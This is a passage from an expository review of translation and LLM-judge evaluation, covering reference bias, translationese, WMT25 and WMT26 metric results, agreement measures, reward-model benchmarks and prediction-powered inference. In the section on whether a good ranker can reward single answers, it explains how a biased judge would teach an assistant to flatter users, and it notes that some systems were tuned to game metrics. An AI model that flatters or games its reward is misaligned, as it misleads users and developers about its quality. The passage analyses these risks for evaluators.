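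This hardly ever happened. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.885 for Chinese to English and 0.854 for English to Spanish, while BLEU's correlations with the ratings against post-edits were only 0.399 and 0.588. Ma and colleagues found one clear exception in each language pair. In the Chinese data, the reference contained a mistake. In the Spanish data, the source was "A straightforward man", which the machine translated as "Un hombre sencillo" (an unpretentious man) and the reference as "Un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Both translations are defensible, but the machine's got a low score. Ma and colleagues treat this as a single odd case, though it is a clear example of reference bias on a source with two meanings.

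The later experiment is the better one, and it makes a strong bias unlikely, but a weaker one could still exist. Most of the Chinese–English translations were poor, with average scores below 3 out of 5, and gross errors lower a score whatever the reference, which could have hidden a weak bias. When the best systems are less than a point apart on a 100-point scale, a bias too small to notice in 2017 could decide which comes first.

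### Translationese

A set of references can also share a bias. Human translators, as well as machines, write **translationese**, a style that tends to keep the source's word order and sentence structure and to simplify. If all the references are in this style, BLEU will give higher scores to machines that also translate phrase by phrase.

In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) tested how reference translations affect evaluation by asking linguists to reword the German references for the English–German news texts from WMT 2019. The linguists changed very little in a first trial, so they were then told to paraphrase "as much as possible", using synonyms and new sentence structures. In one headline, for example, the bells of St. Martin's fall silent as churches in Harlem struggle. A paraphrase restructured the sentence so that the churches'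 problems silence the bells.

The researchers then compared three systems. One had learned only from texts paired with their translations. The other two had also learned from text originally written in German, which makes a system's output more natural.

| System | Human score | BLEU, usual references | BLEU, paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired texts only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
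| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

BLEU ranked the system that people liked least first when it used the usual references. It ranked all three systems correctly with the paraphrased references, but the gaps between the systems are tiny, and a random order of three systems would be right one time in six. The 22 systems from WMT 2019 are better evidence. For them, the paraphrased references raised Kendall's tau between BLEU's ranking and the human ranking from 0.72 to 0.79. For the 2018 systems, tau rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

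The matching sequences suggest that this is because a paraphrase is much harder to match by accident. For the best system of 2019, the four-word sequence that most often matched the usual references was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which matched 28 times. Matches with the paraphrases were rarer but had more content, such as the words for a 7.5-magnitude earthquake.

The paraphrases were more useful as references than the translations they came from, even though raters judged them slightly less accurate (81.8 against 85.3). Scoring against two ordinary references, which is supposed to allow for different wordings, helped less than scoring against a single paraphrase, presumably because both translators had the same habits. Freitag and colleagues wondered whether researchers had abandoned good translation methods because they got low BLEU scores.

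Translationese in the source texts causes a different problem by making the test too easy. Half of the 2018 English–German test set was German text that people had translated into English. Yvette Graham, Barry Haddow and Philipp Koehn showed in 2020 that including such texts could change an evaluation's conclusions, and recommended leaving them out. Paraphrasing the references doesn't help, because the fault is in the source texts.

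### When the machine is better than the reference

All this assumes that the reference is correct. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, checked how professional MQM raters had scored WMT's references. In 2022 and 2023, the human reference came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, no reference came first in any of the three pairs, and the four references ranked second, sixth, eighth and ninth. The raters marked at least one error in between 19% and 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair and year.

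Kim and colleagues also damaged good references on purpose and measured how metric scores changed. For five of the seven kinds of damage, including typos and added sentences, the rankings of nine systems barely changed, with at most 2 of 36 pairs swapping places. When a language model replaced names in the references with other names, the translations' scores on chrF, a metric that counts matching sequences of characters, rose in 98% of cases, by 43 points on average.

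The swapped names alone are unlikely to explain this rise of 43 points. Swapping a name in the reference should remove matches unless the translation happens to contain the new name. The rise suggests that the altered references had become much closer to the translations in some other way. It was largest when the fewest names had changed, which fits that explanation. The paper's conclusion that metrics fail to detect wrong names therefore needs another test.

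A smaller experiment in the paper used errors that human translators had made naturally. WMT 2024 had two human translations of its English–German texts, so one could serve as the reference for the other. Translations with no marked errors had an average chrF score of 59.9 against a clean reference and 52.2 against a flawed one. But a metric that doesn't use a reference also gave the second group lower scores (0.895 instead of 0.963). Passages that one translator gets wrong are probably difficult, which may account for some of the drop.

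### Why evaluators still want references

The results of WMT25 don't support doing without references. In the 14 language pairs that had references, the three metrics that agreed best with human raters on single segments all compared the translation with a reference, and one of them was chrF. Lavie and colleagues, who organised the competition, were surprised that such simple methods beat language models.

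The cleanest comparison is between two versions of TASER, a judge built on OpenAI's o3 model, one with a reference translation and one without. With the reference, its agreement with people was 0.846 on whole systems and 0.549 on single segments, where 1 would be perfect. Without it, the figures were 0.833 and 0.499. The reference helped TASER only a little in ranking systems and more in judging single segments. A plausible reason is that a reference can show what an ambiguous phrase means in one segment, while a judge's misreadings partly cancel out over many segments.

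Good references help more than poor ones. Lavie and colleagues compared five language pairs in which raters had ranked the reference at the top with three in which it ranked around tenth. BLEU and chrF both agreed less with the human ranking of systems in the three pairs with poor references, each by 0.15. However, some judges that never saw a reference had agreement 0.11 to 0.20 higher in those same pairs. Reference quality can't explain that, so the two groups of language pairs must differ in other ways too.

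Good references are expensive, and in 2026 WMT largely stopped commissioning them for its metrics competition. In its call for that year's task, WMT (2026) announced that some language pairs would probably have no references. The others would have machine translations that people had corrected, or **pseudo-references**, which are machine translations that software has selected as references.

Kanojia and colleagues, whose PseudoRef entry appeared earlier among the systems that WMT26 rated, built pseudo-references for 16 language pairs. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, most of them several times with different prompts. Three metrics that need no reference scored all the candidates, and a selection program kept one per document. In an early version, 154 of the winners were apparently in the wrong language. The metrics had preferred fluent Russian or Ukrainian to correct Kazakh or Belarusian.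 The team then added a program that recognises languages and penalised mismatches, which removed the problem. (Nine of the 154 were false alarms, because the program mistook Indonesian for Malay.)

The metric chrF ranked systems as well with the finished pseudo-references as with human translations. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation from scratch, its ranking of 30 systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the human ranking when it used the pseudo-references, and 0.82 when it used the human translations. This comparison used only one metric and only language pairs that had a human translation, so it left out Kazakh and Belarusian, where a substitute is needed most.

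Pseudo-references can also favour the models that wrote them. GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of this set and got the highest chrF score of any system, but human raters placed it eighth. Corrected machine translations probably also favour the system that produced them, since a good post-editor leaves most of its wording alone. Ma and colleagues avoided this by giving every translation its own post-edit.

### Error marks as an anchor

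To save time, some evaluators have software mark likely errors and ask people to correct the marks. Like reference answers, these marks can influence raters before they have made up their minds. Almaghout and colleagues summarise two studies from 2025. In one, by Vilém Zouhar and others, ESA raters who started from automatic marks ended up with 1.6 marked errors per segment, compared with 0.5 for raters who started from nothing. Skipping segments in which the software found no errors cut the budget by 24%. In the other, by Parker Riley and others, professionals who revised automatic MQM marks found errors they would otherwise have missed and took up to 12% less time.

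Almaghout and colleagues describe the increase from 0.5 to 1.6 as better recall, meaning that raters found a larger share of the errors. That is plausible, because unaided raters overlook a great deal, but the count would also rise if raters left false alarms in place. Some software produces many marks that could be false alarms. On WMT25 texts, Kanojia and colleagues found that the metric xCOMET marked 6.77 errors per paragraph where a human rater marked 0.72. Some of the extra marks may be real errors, but the number of xCOMET marks correlated only weakly with people's scores for the translations, at −0.14, against −0.69 for the number of human marks.

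Software can also draw attention away from the errors it misses. In Almaghout and colleagues' comparison on MQM data from 2023, two people's marks for omissions matched with an F1 of 0.36, while four language models matched people's marks with an F1 of 0.06 to 0.30. For punctuation, the F1 was 0.28 between people and 0.02 to 0.06 between the models and people. A rater who mainly checks existing marks has little reason to search the source for a sentence that the translation omits and the software hasn't flagged. Raters will also miss any errors in segments they skip because of the software.

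Error flags can mislead a language model as well. Kanojia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to correct translations with and without xCOMET's error flags. With the flags, it preserved slightly less of the original content, because flagging a number encourages the model to change it even when the number is right.

Zouhar and colleagues reported low over-reliance on the automatic marks in their study. Other evaluators can easily check for it in their own projects by adding some false marks and deleting some true ones. If raters remove the false marks but don't restore the missing ones, the software helps them judge errors but not find them.

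### LLM judges with an answer key

Many developers now put a reference answer into the prompt of an LLM judge. The 2023 study by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues that introduced the test set MT-Bench shows why. GPT-4 often misjudged answers to math problems, including problems it could solve itself, because the wrong answers it was judging misled it. With the standard prompt, it failed in 14 of 20 cases. The researchers then had GPT-4 solve each problem before seeing the answers and gave it that solution as a reference, which reduced the failures to 3.

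Here too the reference anchors the judge, but usefully, because it holds the judge to a solution the judge reached before anyone could mislead it. The method depends on that solution being right. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Michael Krumdick and colleagues collected human verdicts on whether 1,200 model answers were correct. LLM judges that agreed well with people overall agreed much less on questions they couldn't answer themselves. The researchers recommend giving the judge a correct answer written by a person. With better references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more closely than the much stronger GPT-4o did with model-written ones.

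If a judge writes its own reference and gets it wrong, the reference will also favor an assistant that makes the same mistake over one that answers correctly. Current models can solve far harder problems than GPT-4 could in 2023, so they will write fewer wrong references for questions at that level. But developers mostly want to test new assistants on questions that the best models still get wrong, and a judge's own references are least reliable on those.

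### When the question is a translation

Translationese matters for assistants even without a reference answer. Many tests in languages other than English are machine-translated English questions. Kreutzer and colleagues took 250 human-written questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish and machine-translated them into another language and back. Two small models, Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma2 9B, answered the original and the translated versions, and GPT-4o picked the better answer each time.

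The increase in Aya's lead from 0.18 to 0.32, mentioned earlier, matches only one of the four translation systems.

| Translation system | Quality of the translated questions (out of 100) | Increase in Aya's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 93.7 | 0.02 |
| Command A | 92.8 | 0.05 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 90.6 | 0.14 |
| NLLB | 90.0 | 0.06 |

Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that Aya copes better with clumsy questions because it saw translated text in training. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why NLLB's translations, the worst of the four, helped Aya less than half as much as Aya Expanse 32B's. Aya Expanse 32B, whose translations helped most, is a larger model from the same family as the winning Aya model. Perhaps the smaller model better understood questions written in the larger one's style. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, and it covers only one pair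 of models. Still, when translated questions are unavoidable, it is safer to translate them with a system from a different family than any model in the test.

### A question with one answer and a request for advice

Suppose someone asks an assistant how many days there are from 3 March to 17 May, and the reference answer is 75. An LLM judge with this reference can accept "75 days", "ten weeks and five days" or a page of working that ends in the right number, because it only has to compare the results. BLEU could not do this. A reference is very useful here, because the person who wrote it has already done the difficult part and the wording doesn't matter.

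A wrong reference answer can also lead the judge to reject correct answers. If the reference's author had counted both the first and the last day, the reference would be 76 instead of 75, and the judge would fail every assistant that counted in the usual way. A sensible precaution is to have the judge solve the problem first and to send any disagreement with the reference to a person. If several good assistants agree on an answer that differs from the reference, the reference is the first thing to check.

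Suppose a gardener asks why their tomato leaves are turning yellow, and a horticulturalist writes a reference answer that explains nitrogen deficiency, notes that it usually shows first in the lower leaves, and recommends a feed. One assistant asks the gardener which leaves turned yellow first, and another recommends a feed straight away. A judge that scores similarity to the reference will rate the second answer higher, although the horticulturalist might well have preferred the first. The reference combines facts that every answer should respect with the author's own choices, such as how many causes to discuss and whether to ask a question, and the judge doesn't distinguish between the two.

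The rubrics described in the previous section solve part of this problem, because whoever writes a rubric has to decide what is essential. One could also give the judge the reference as a source of facts and instruct it not to penalise answers for taking another approach. Whether judges follow this instruction needs testing, for example by giving them two references with the same facts organised differently and checking whether the winner changes. Fomicheva and Specia ran much the same test with human judges.

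As in Ma and colleagues' post-edits, the horticulturalist could correct each assistant's answer, changing only what has to change, instead of writing one model answer. Each answer would then have a reference in its own style, and a good answer would need no changes, however unusual it was. A specialist would have to check every answer, so this only suits small tests. The amount of correction is also a poor measure of harm, since changing a single digit can correct a fertiliser dose that would kill the plants. The horticulturalist would still have to mark how serious each error was.

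## How well automatic scores agree with people

A horticulturalist can correct a few dozen answers by hand, but a developer who wants to compare ten versions of an assistant on a thousand questions needs automatic scores and has to know how far to trust them. A meta-evaluation measures how well automatic scores agree with human scores. Translation researchers have argued for years about what "agree" should mean, because a metric can agree almost perfectly in one sense and be useless in another. They now mainly use four measures of agreement.

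| Measure | Question it answers | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Do the metric's scores rise and fall in proportion to people's scores? | 0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | Of two systems, how often does the metric pick the one people rate higher? | 0.5 |
| Soft pairwise accuracy | Does the metric draw the same conclusion about two systems as people do, with similar certainty? | About 0.5 |
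| Accuracy with ties | Of two translations of the same text, how often does the metric correctly say which is better, or that they are equal? | Depends on how common ties are |

### How one bad system inflates a correlation

The usual **correlation** is Pearson's, which is 1 when the points on a graph of human scores against metric scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and −1 when they lie on a falling one. Suppose people and a metric have both scored four systems:

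| System | People | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| W | 80 | 62 |
| X | 81 | 61 |
| Y | 82 | 60 |
| Z | 40 | 20 |

The metric ranks the three good systems in exactly the wrong order, even though the correlation is about 0.997. It orders only three of the six pairs correctly, and all three include Z, which is bad enough to reject without a metric. Without Z, the correlation is −1. Including Z makes the correlation high because Z is so far from the others that the best-fitting line runs from Z to the cluster at the top, and the order within the cluster hardly affects the fit.

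Nitika Mathur, Timothy Baldwin and Trevor Cohn showed in 2020 that this had happened in real WMT data. Some metrics owed their high correlations to one or two very poor systems, and researchers had drawn overconfident conclusions from them. They proposed removing outliers before computing the correlation. They measured how far each system was from the median human score and dropped any system whose distance was more than about 3.7 times the median distance. In the example, the median score is 80.5 and the median distance is 1 point, so Z, which is 40.5 points from the median score, is dropped.

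Removing outliers also has drawbacks. The correlation no longer reflects a metric's ability to recognise a terrible system, which is modest but real. Fewer systems also remain, and a correlation over three or four points can change greatly when one score moves slightly.

### Counting correct decisions

Most people who use a metric want to know which of two systems to release. Tom Kocmi and others at Microsoft argued in 2021 that researchers should therefore test metrics on that decision. **Pairwise accuracy** is the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do. The metric in the example scores 0.5, no better than a coin. (Without ties, Kendall's tau contains the same information, since it equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1.)

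The Microsoft team had 2.3 million human judgments of 4,380 systems, far more than any WMT round. COMET, a neural network trained on earlier human ratings, agreed with the human judges on which of two systems was better about 83% of the time, while BLEU agreed about 75% of the time. The team concluded that relying on BLEU alone had led to bad decisions about which systems to deploy.

Pairwise accuracy treats all pairs alike, however. If people score two systems at 80.1 and 80.0, their order is mostly luck, but a metric that reverses it loses as much as one that prefers Z to Y. Brian Thompson and colleagues proposed **soft pairwise accuracy** in 2024 to correct this. For each pair of systems, it compares two p-values, one from the human scores and one from the metric's. A p-value near 0 means strong evidence that the first system is better, one near 1 means strong evidence for the second,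 and 0.5 means no evidence either way. The measure is the average over all pairs of

1 − |p from people − p from the metric|

Suppose people's scores give a p-value of 0.45 and the metric's scores give 0.55. Plain pairwise accuracy counts this as an error, but the soft version gives 0.90 because both sets of scores show almost no difference between the systems. If people are nearly certain that the first system is better (0.02) and the metric only slightly favors it (0.45), plain accuracy gives full credit and the soft version gives 0.57.

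Lavie and colleagues calculated both versions of the measure for the WMT25 metrics. The scores hardly changed, but the soft version separated the metrics into 20 significantly different groups instead of 10. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) object that a p-value measures neither the size of a difference nor the probability that it is real, so they regard the soft version as a rule of thumb. Their objection seems fair, but the soft version is still useful because it distinguishes twice as many groups.

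### Why ties matter for single outputs

Two systems almost never have exactly the same average score, but two translations of one sentence often tie, for example because the rater found no errors in either. Daniel Deutsch, George Foster and Markus Freitag pointed out in 2023 that the older measures of agreement handled ties badly, because a metric got no credit for correctly giving two equally good translations the same score. This had become a practical problem because language models tend to give round scores, which often tie, while metrics like COMET produce long decimals, which almost never do.

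A measure called **accuracy with ties** counts a pair of translations as correct if the metric orders them correctly or correctly predicts a tie. To avoid penalizing metrics whose scores have many decimal places, a step called tie calibration finds the gap below which two scores should count as equal. Suppose people give four translations of a sentence 90, 90, 90 and 50, and a metric gives them 0.91, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.60. Without tie calibration, the metric predicts no ties and gets three of the six pairs right. If gaps under 0.05 count as ties, it gets all six right.

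The measure has no fixed baseline. A metric that gives every translation the same score would be right on half the pairs in this example, because half are ties, but it would be right on none in data without ties.

### What WMT25 found

The table shows some of the WMT25 results, averaged over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. The systems column gives soft pairwise accuracy, and the segments column gives accuracy with ties.

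| Metric | What it does | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Language model, prompted to give a score | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | Language model, prompted to give a score | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Compares word meanings with the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Compares character sequences with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | Neural network trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
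| Sentinel-cand | Sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | Sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Language models were best at ranking translation systems, but the older reference-based methods did better on single segments. COMET and similar metrics did worse than in previous years. Lavie and colleagues suggest several reasons, including harder and longer texts and a wider range of languages, but don't settle on one. Some translation systems had also been tuned to score well on such metrics, a problem discussed in the next section.

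The organisers included the two Sentinel metrics as a check, since both lack information that a judge needs and should therefore do badly. Sentinel-src scores a translation without using the translation itself, so all translations of a text get the same score and every pair is a tie. Its 0.193 is in effect the share of pairs that the human rater scored equally. A metric that ordered translations at random and never predicted a tie would be right on half of the remaining pairs, or about 0.40 of the total. The best result, 0.558, is not very far above that.

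Sentinel-cand's result is more troubling because the metric agreed with people on single segments slightly more often than GPT-4.1 did, even though it never receives the source text and so can't check accuracy. Perhaps fluent translations are usually accurate too, or the human raters paid most attention to how the text read.

Claude 4's 0.352 is lower than random ordering would achieve, probably because it gave many translations the same round score. Tie calibration can't fix this, because it can turn small gaps into ties but can't break existing ties. If this explanation is right, the language models' weakness on single segments comes partly from the coarse scale they use, and asking them for finer distinctions might help.

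### When people would notice the difference

When a new system gains a point on some metric, its developer may want to know whether people would notice. Lavie and colleagues estimated how large a lead must be for the difference in metric scores to be significant, and how large it must be for 80% confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference.

| Metric | Significant on the metric | Significant to people |
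|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| TASER with a reference | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

People need a gap about four times as large. Scoring thousands of outputs consistently can make tiny differences in a metric's scores detectable, but those differences may have nothing to do with quality. Researchers have often treated a gain of 0.5 BLEU as an improvement, but it is too small by either standard. The organisers stress that these figures are meant to help readers interpret the scores and don't replace a human evaluation.

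### The worst translations

A metric's average agreement with people is also weak evidence of whether it can detect catastrophic translations. Lavie and colleagues called a translation catastrophic if a human rater gave it less than 10 out of 100. For each metric, they chose the threshold score that best separated catastrophic translations from the rest. They measured the separation with F1, which is high only if the metric catches most of the catastrophic translations and raises few false alarms. The test was generous because they chose each threshold on the same data they tested it on.

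For English to Serbian, where some systems wrote in Latin script instead of the requested Cyrillic, a second human rater reached 86%. Claude 4 reached 73%, and GEMBA-v2, a prompt for a smaller version of GPT-4.1, reached only 29%. GEMBA-v2 was among the better metrics for ranking systems, with a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.811, but it would have been a poor choice for stopping bad translations from reaching customers.

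The Egyptian Arabic results make the automatic systems look better than they are. The systems scored between 76 and 84%, against 98% for the second human. But about 60% of the translations were in the wrong variety of Arabic and got zero points, so a program that called every translation catastrophic would also have reached about 76%. On Estonian, Icelandic and Russian, where catastrophes had other causes, both the automatic systems and the second human did poorly, though some systems did slightly better than the human.

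### What changed in 2026

WMT26 changed the measure for single segments again. According to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, the official evaluation kept soft pairwise accuracy for systems but used **pairwise difference Pearson** for segments. For each pair of translations of the same text, this measure calculates the gap between their human scores and the gap between their metric scores, then correlates the human gaps with the metric gaps over many pairs. Ties need no special treatment, since a gap of zero is treated like any other value.

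"Don't Sweat the Small Stuff", a 2025 paper by Colten DiIanni and Daniel Deutsch, introduced this measure, which gives little weight to small differences in quality. If W, X, Y and Z were four translations of one sentence, the measure would again give the metric in the earlier example 0.997. Reversing the order of the three good translations would barely lower the metric's result, because the gaps between them and the bad one are so much larger. With thousands of pairs, no single translation can determine the result as Z did, but serious failures still count for much more than fine distinctions. This weighting suits someone who wants to catch bad translations better than someone who has to choose between two good ones.

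WMT26 also tested how well metrics could identify segments that need no correction. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, entered a system that has GPT-5.4 score each segment without listing errors or giving reasons. Someone then has to choose the score a segment needs to pass. The best threshold on last year's data might be wrong for this year's, since the human raters were using the new contrastive protocol. Garland and Berger therefore looked for a prompt whose results stayed nearly the same over a wide range of thresholds, even if another prompt did slightly better at its best threshold. Developers who want an automatic judge to decide whether an answer is safe to send have the same problem and could take the same precaution.

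### Judges of open-ended answers

All these results concern translation. The most direct test of the same methods on assistants' answers is *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). Four of the five people who wrote *Déjà Vu*, including Kreutzer, were on the team, so the task was partly an attempt to supply the meta-evaluation that *Déjà Vu* had said was missing. No outside team submitted a valid entry, and the organisers ran well-known models themselves.

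The researchers began with 100 English questions. Three researchers wrote a few, and two language models generated similar ones, which the researchers edited. One question is a request for a news report on the opening of a shopping complex, including who will enjoy it and what there is to do there. Others are requests for ideas, information or help with professional writing. Language models then adapted the questions to other languages and countries, and people corrected any that did not read naturally.

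People rated the answers of 16 models to 46 of these questions in ten languages, about 7,400 answers in all. They scored each answer from 1 to 7 on three criteria: whether it followed the instructions, sounded natural and was coherent. Thirteen language models then judged the same answers with the same instructions. The table shows how well some of them agreed with the human raters. The figures for single answers are accuracies with ties, averaged over the three criteria.

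| Judge | Ranking systems | Single answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| GPT 4.1 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Command A | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The best judges ranked systems almost the same way people did. On single answers, even the best were right only a little more than half the time. They did worst on naturalness, where no judge scored above 0.55, even though people saw the largest differences between models there.

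The 0.95 for ranking systems can't be compared directly with the 0.57 for single answers. Two systems rarely tie, so a judge who guesses gets about half the pairs right. Two single answers on a seven-point scale often tie, which leaves three possible verdicts instead of two. If the human scores were the same for 40% of pairs, a judge who gave every answer a 6 would score 0.40, and one who always guessed an order would score 0.30. Mistral 7B is a rough baseline for this data. It was close to guessing when it ranked systems, and it scored 0.45 on single answers. Compared with that, the best judges' 0.57 is a real but small improvement. Two people wouldn't agree on every pair either, so the highest realistic score is well below 1.

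The 0.95 means the judge ordered about 114 of the 120 pairs of systems correctly, but it doesn't show how often the judge is right about models of similar quality. The human averages ran from 6.13 for GPT 4.1 down to 4.27 for Mistral 7B, and the top ten of the sixteen models were within 0.26 points of each other. A judge that guessed at random among those ten but got every other pair right would still score about 0.81, because it would get all 75 pairs that involve at least one of the six weaker models and about half of the other 45. This is a milder version of the problem with system Z. It matters because a developer usually wants to compare two good models, or last month's version with this month's.

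Two features of the design limit what the result can show. All 13 judges were also among the 16 models under evaluation, so each rated its own answers, and language models are known to favour their own output. The criteria left out whether the answers were true. If an answer followed the instructions and was natural and coherent but contained invented facts, a judge that gave it top marks would still have agreed with the raters.

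A second part of the task did include such a criterion. Models summarised several customer reviews written in different languages, and raters scored the summaries for faithfulness, coverage, naturalness and coherence. The best automatic judges' agreement with the raters reached 0.91 on systems and about 0.5 on single summaries. GPT 4.1 had the highest average on single summaries (0.51), although it gave perfect scores to almost everything that several of the models wrote. Such a judge predicts many ties, and if people also gave many summaries the same high score, it will often be right without distinguishing good summaries from bad. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the judges may rank systems well because of superficial features of the text that correlate with quality.

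These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well do better on single answers, but the two numbers mean the same thing whichever model is the judge.

### Is a good ranker good enough to reward single answers?

Developers who use a judge for training rely on its scores for single answers. A judge that ranks systems correctly 95% of the time may not be reliable enough for this, depending on what kind of mistakes it makes.

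Suppose assistant A's answers are better than assistant B's by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and the judge's estimate of the gap on any one question has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The middle column of the table shows how likely the judge is to put A first. The last column shows the same probability when the judge also gives longer answers an extra half point and B's answers are always longer.

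| Questions | Random error only | Random error and a bonus for length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 46% |
| 46 | 85% | 25% |
| 460 | 99.9% | 2% |

If a judge makes only random errors, it will almost always pick the better system over 460 questions, even if it is barely better than chance on each one. Bias doesn't average out, so adding questions only makes the biased judge more likely to conclude that B is better overall.

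A test on systems would expose the bias in this example, because B writes longer answers than A. It wouldn't expose a bias if all the systems behaved alike. Suppose every assistant begins half its answers by complimenting the user on the question, and the judge gives these answers an extra half point. Every system's average rises by a quarter of a point, so the ranking doesn't change. During training, though, the judge compares several answers by the same assistant to the same question. The answers with a compliment will win more often than they should, so the assistant will learn to flatter, even if the judge ranks the systems perfectly.

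An accuracy of 0.57 on single answers doesn't by itself make a judge unfit for training. Training also averages over a huge number of answers, so random errors should largely cancel out, slowing learning without pushing it in any particular direction. A judge with an accuracy of 0.57 and purely random errors could be safer than one with 0.70 whose errors all favour confident answers. Random errors do matter when a developer acts on a single score, for example to block an unsafe answer, because there are no other scores to average it with.

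So neither figure is enough, and developers also need to know whether the judge's errors have a pattern. A simple check is to collect the pairs of answers on which the judge and careful human raters disagree. If the errors are random, the judge should have picked the longer answer in about half of these pairs. If it picked the longer one in 150 of 200, it probably has a bias towards length, although the raters could also be biased towards brevity. The same check works for compliments, bullet points or a confident tone.

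Comparing an automatic judge with human raters won't reveal a bias that the raters share with it. Detecting that bias requires better raters or questions whose answers someone has checked.

### Benchmarks for reward models

The best-known benchmark for reward models is RewardBench, which Nathan Lambert and colleagues released in 2024. Each item has a question, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model passes if it gives the better answer the higher reward. Random guessing would get 50% right. The best models soon got more than 90% right, partly because some items pair an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model. When a reward model is used to train an assistant, it has to rank answers from that same assistant, which are usually much closer in quality.

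RewardBench 2, from 2025, is harder. In most of its categories the model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives only 25%, and a score of 70% may reflect more skill than 80% on the original. One category tests ties, using questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow". A good reward model should score all the correct answers above the wrong ones, without scoring red much higher than green. Translation researchers had made a similar change two years earlier, when they began giving metrics credit for correctly predicting that two translations are equally good.

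Reward models can also be much less reliable in some languages than in others. For M-RewardBench, Srishti Gureja and colleagues translated the original benchmark into 23 languages and found that reward models did clearly worse outside English. Some of that drop may come from the translations, since scores were higher when the translations were better. But the Serbian results from WMT25 show that an average over many languages can hide a complete failure in one of them, so developers should test a judge separately in every language they offer.

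### Combining a judge with a few human labels

Human scoring is expensive, but automatic scores may be biased, so Gao and colleagues combine the two with a statistical method called **prediction-powered inference**. People score a small sample of outputs, and a metric scores these and many more. The researchers then use the small sample to correct the metric.

Suppose a developer compares two assistants on 1,000 questions. Specialists score both assistants' answers to 100 of them, and a judge scores all the answers.

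1. On the 100 questions, the specialists put A ahead by 2 points on average.
2. On the same 100 questions, the judge puts A ahead by 5 points.
3. On the other 900, the judge puts A ahead by only 3 points.

By the judge's reckoning, the 100 questions happened to suit A better than the rest did, so the specialists' 2 points are probably too high. The formula for the corrected estimate is

lead = w × (judge's lead on the 900) + (specialists' lead on the 100) − w × (judge's lead on the 100)

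The weight w depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the specialists'. If w is 0.5, A's estimated lead is 1.5 + 2 − 2.5 = 1 point. The judge's general preference for A doesn't affect this estimate. If the judge gave A another 4 points on every question, the leads of 5 and 3 would become 9 and 7, and the estimate would still be 1 point.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on WMT data from 2022 to 2024, using between 20 and 200 human-scored segments and 800 that only a metric had scored. Without the human scores, GEMBA, an earlier version of the prompt that did badly on Serbian, gave very narrow margins of error for the gap between two systems. These margins should have contained the true gap 95% of the time but did so only about 30% of the time. The combined method's margins contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from the human scores alone.

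Automatic metrics can replace only a modest share of human ratings. That share is roughly the square of the correlation between the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores when two systems translate the same text. A correlation of 0.4 would replace 16% of the ratings, and replacing half would take a correlation of about 0.71. On the data from 2022 and 2023, the best metric for each language pair would have replaced between 9% and 19%. BLEU would have replaced about 1% or less for most language pairs.

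The metric that ranks systems best may not save the most work. For English to German in 2022, a 2020 version of COMET came first of 31 metrics on soft pairwise accuracy but tenth on savings. A version of Google's MetricX came sixth on soft pairwise accuracy and first on savings. Savings depend on how closely a metric's scores track people's scores from one text to the next, so a developer choosing a judge to save work should look at how well it scores single outputs.

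The experiments also support having both systems answer the same questions. When each system answered different questions, the uncertainty of a human-only evaluation (measured as variance) more than doubled on the 2022 data, though it rose by less than a fifth on the 2023 data. Evaluators with very few human scores should also choose their significance test carefully. In simulations with 20 scored items, the standard test had a false positive rate of up to 12% instead of the intended 5%. A test that repeatedly swaps the two systems' scores at random stayed close to 5%.

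Gao and colleagues tested the method only on translation, but its formula isn't specific to translation. For assistants, the number of human labels it saves depends on how good the judge is. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in a 2025 paper that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can save more than half of the human labels. This limit matters to developers testing their strongest model, because they have no stronger one to use as a judge.

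The method also moves the estimate towards the views of the people who supply the labels. If they are hurried and prefer confident answers, the corrected estimate will favour confident answers too. The savings are probably best spent on fewer but better labels, for instance from specialists with half an hour per question instead of crowd workers with two minutes. Even then, the method corrects only the average. The developer learns how far A is ahead of B but not which of the judge's 900 other verdicts were wrong, so the method can't correct the scores a judge gives individual answers during training.

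## What happens when a score becomes the training target

A metric's measured agreement with people describes the particular set of outputs on which it was measured. When a developer uses the metric to train a system or choose among its outputs, the outputs shift toward text that the metric scores highly. Some of that text is better, but some only has a feature that the metric overrates.

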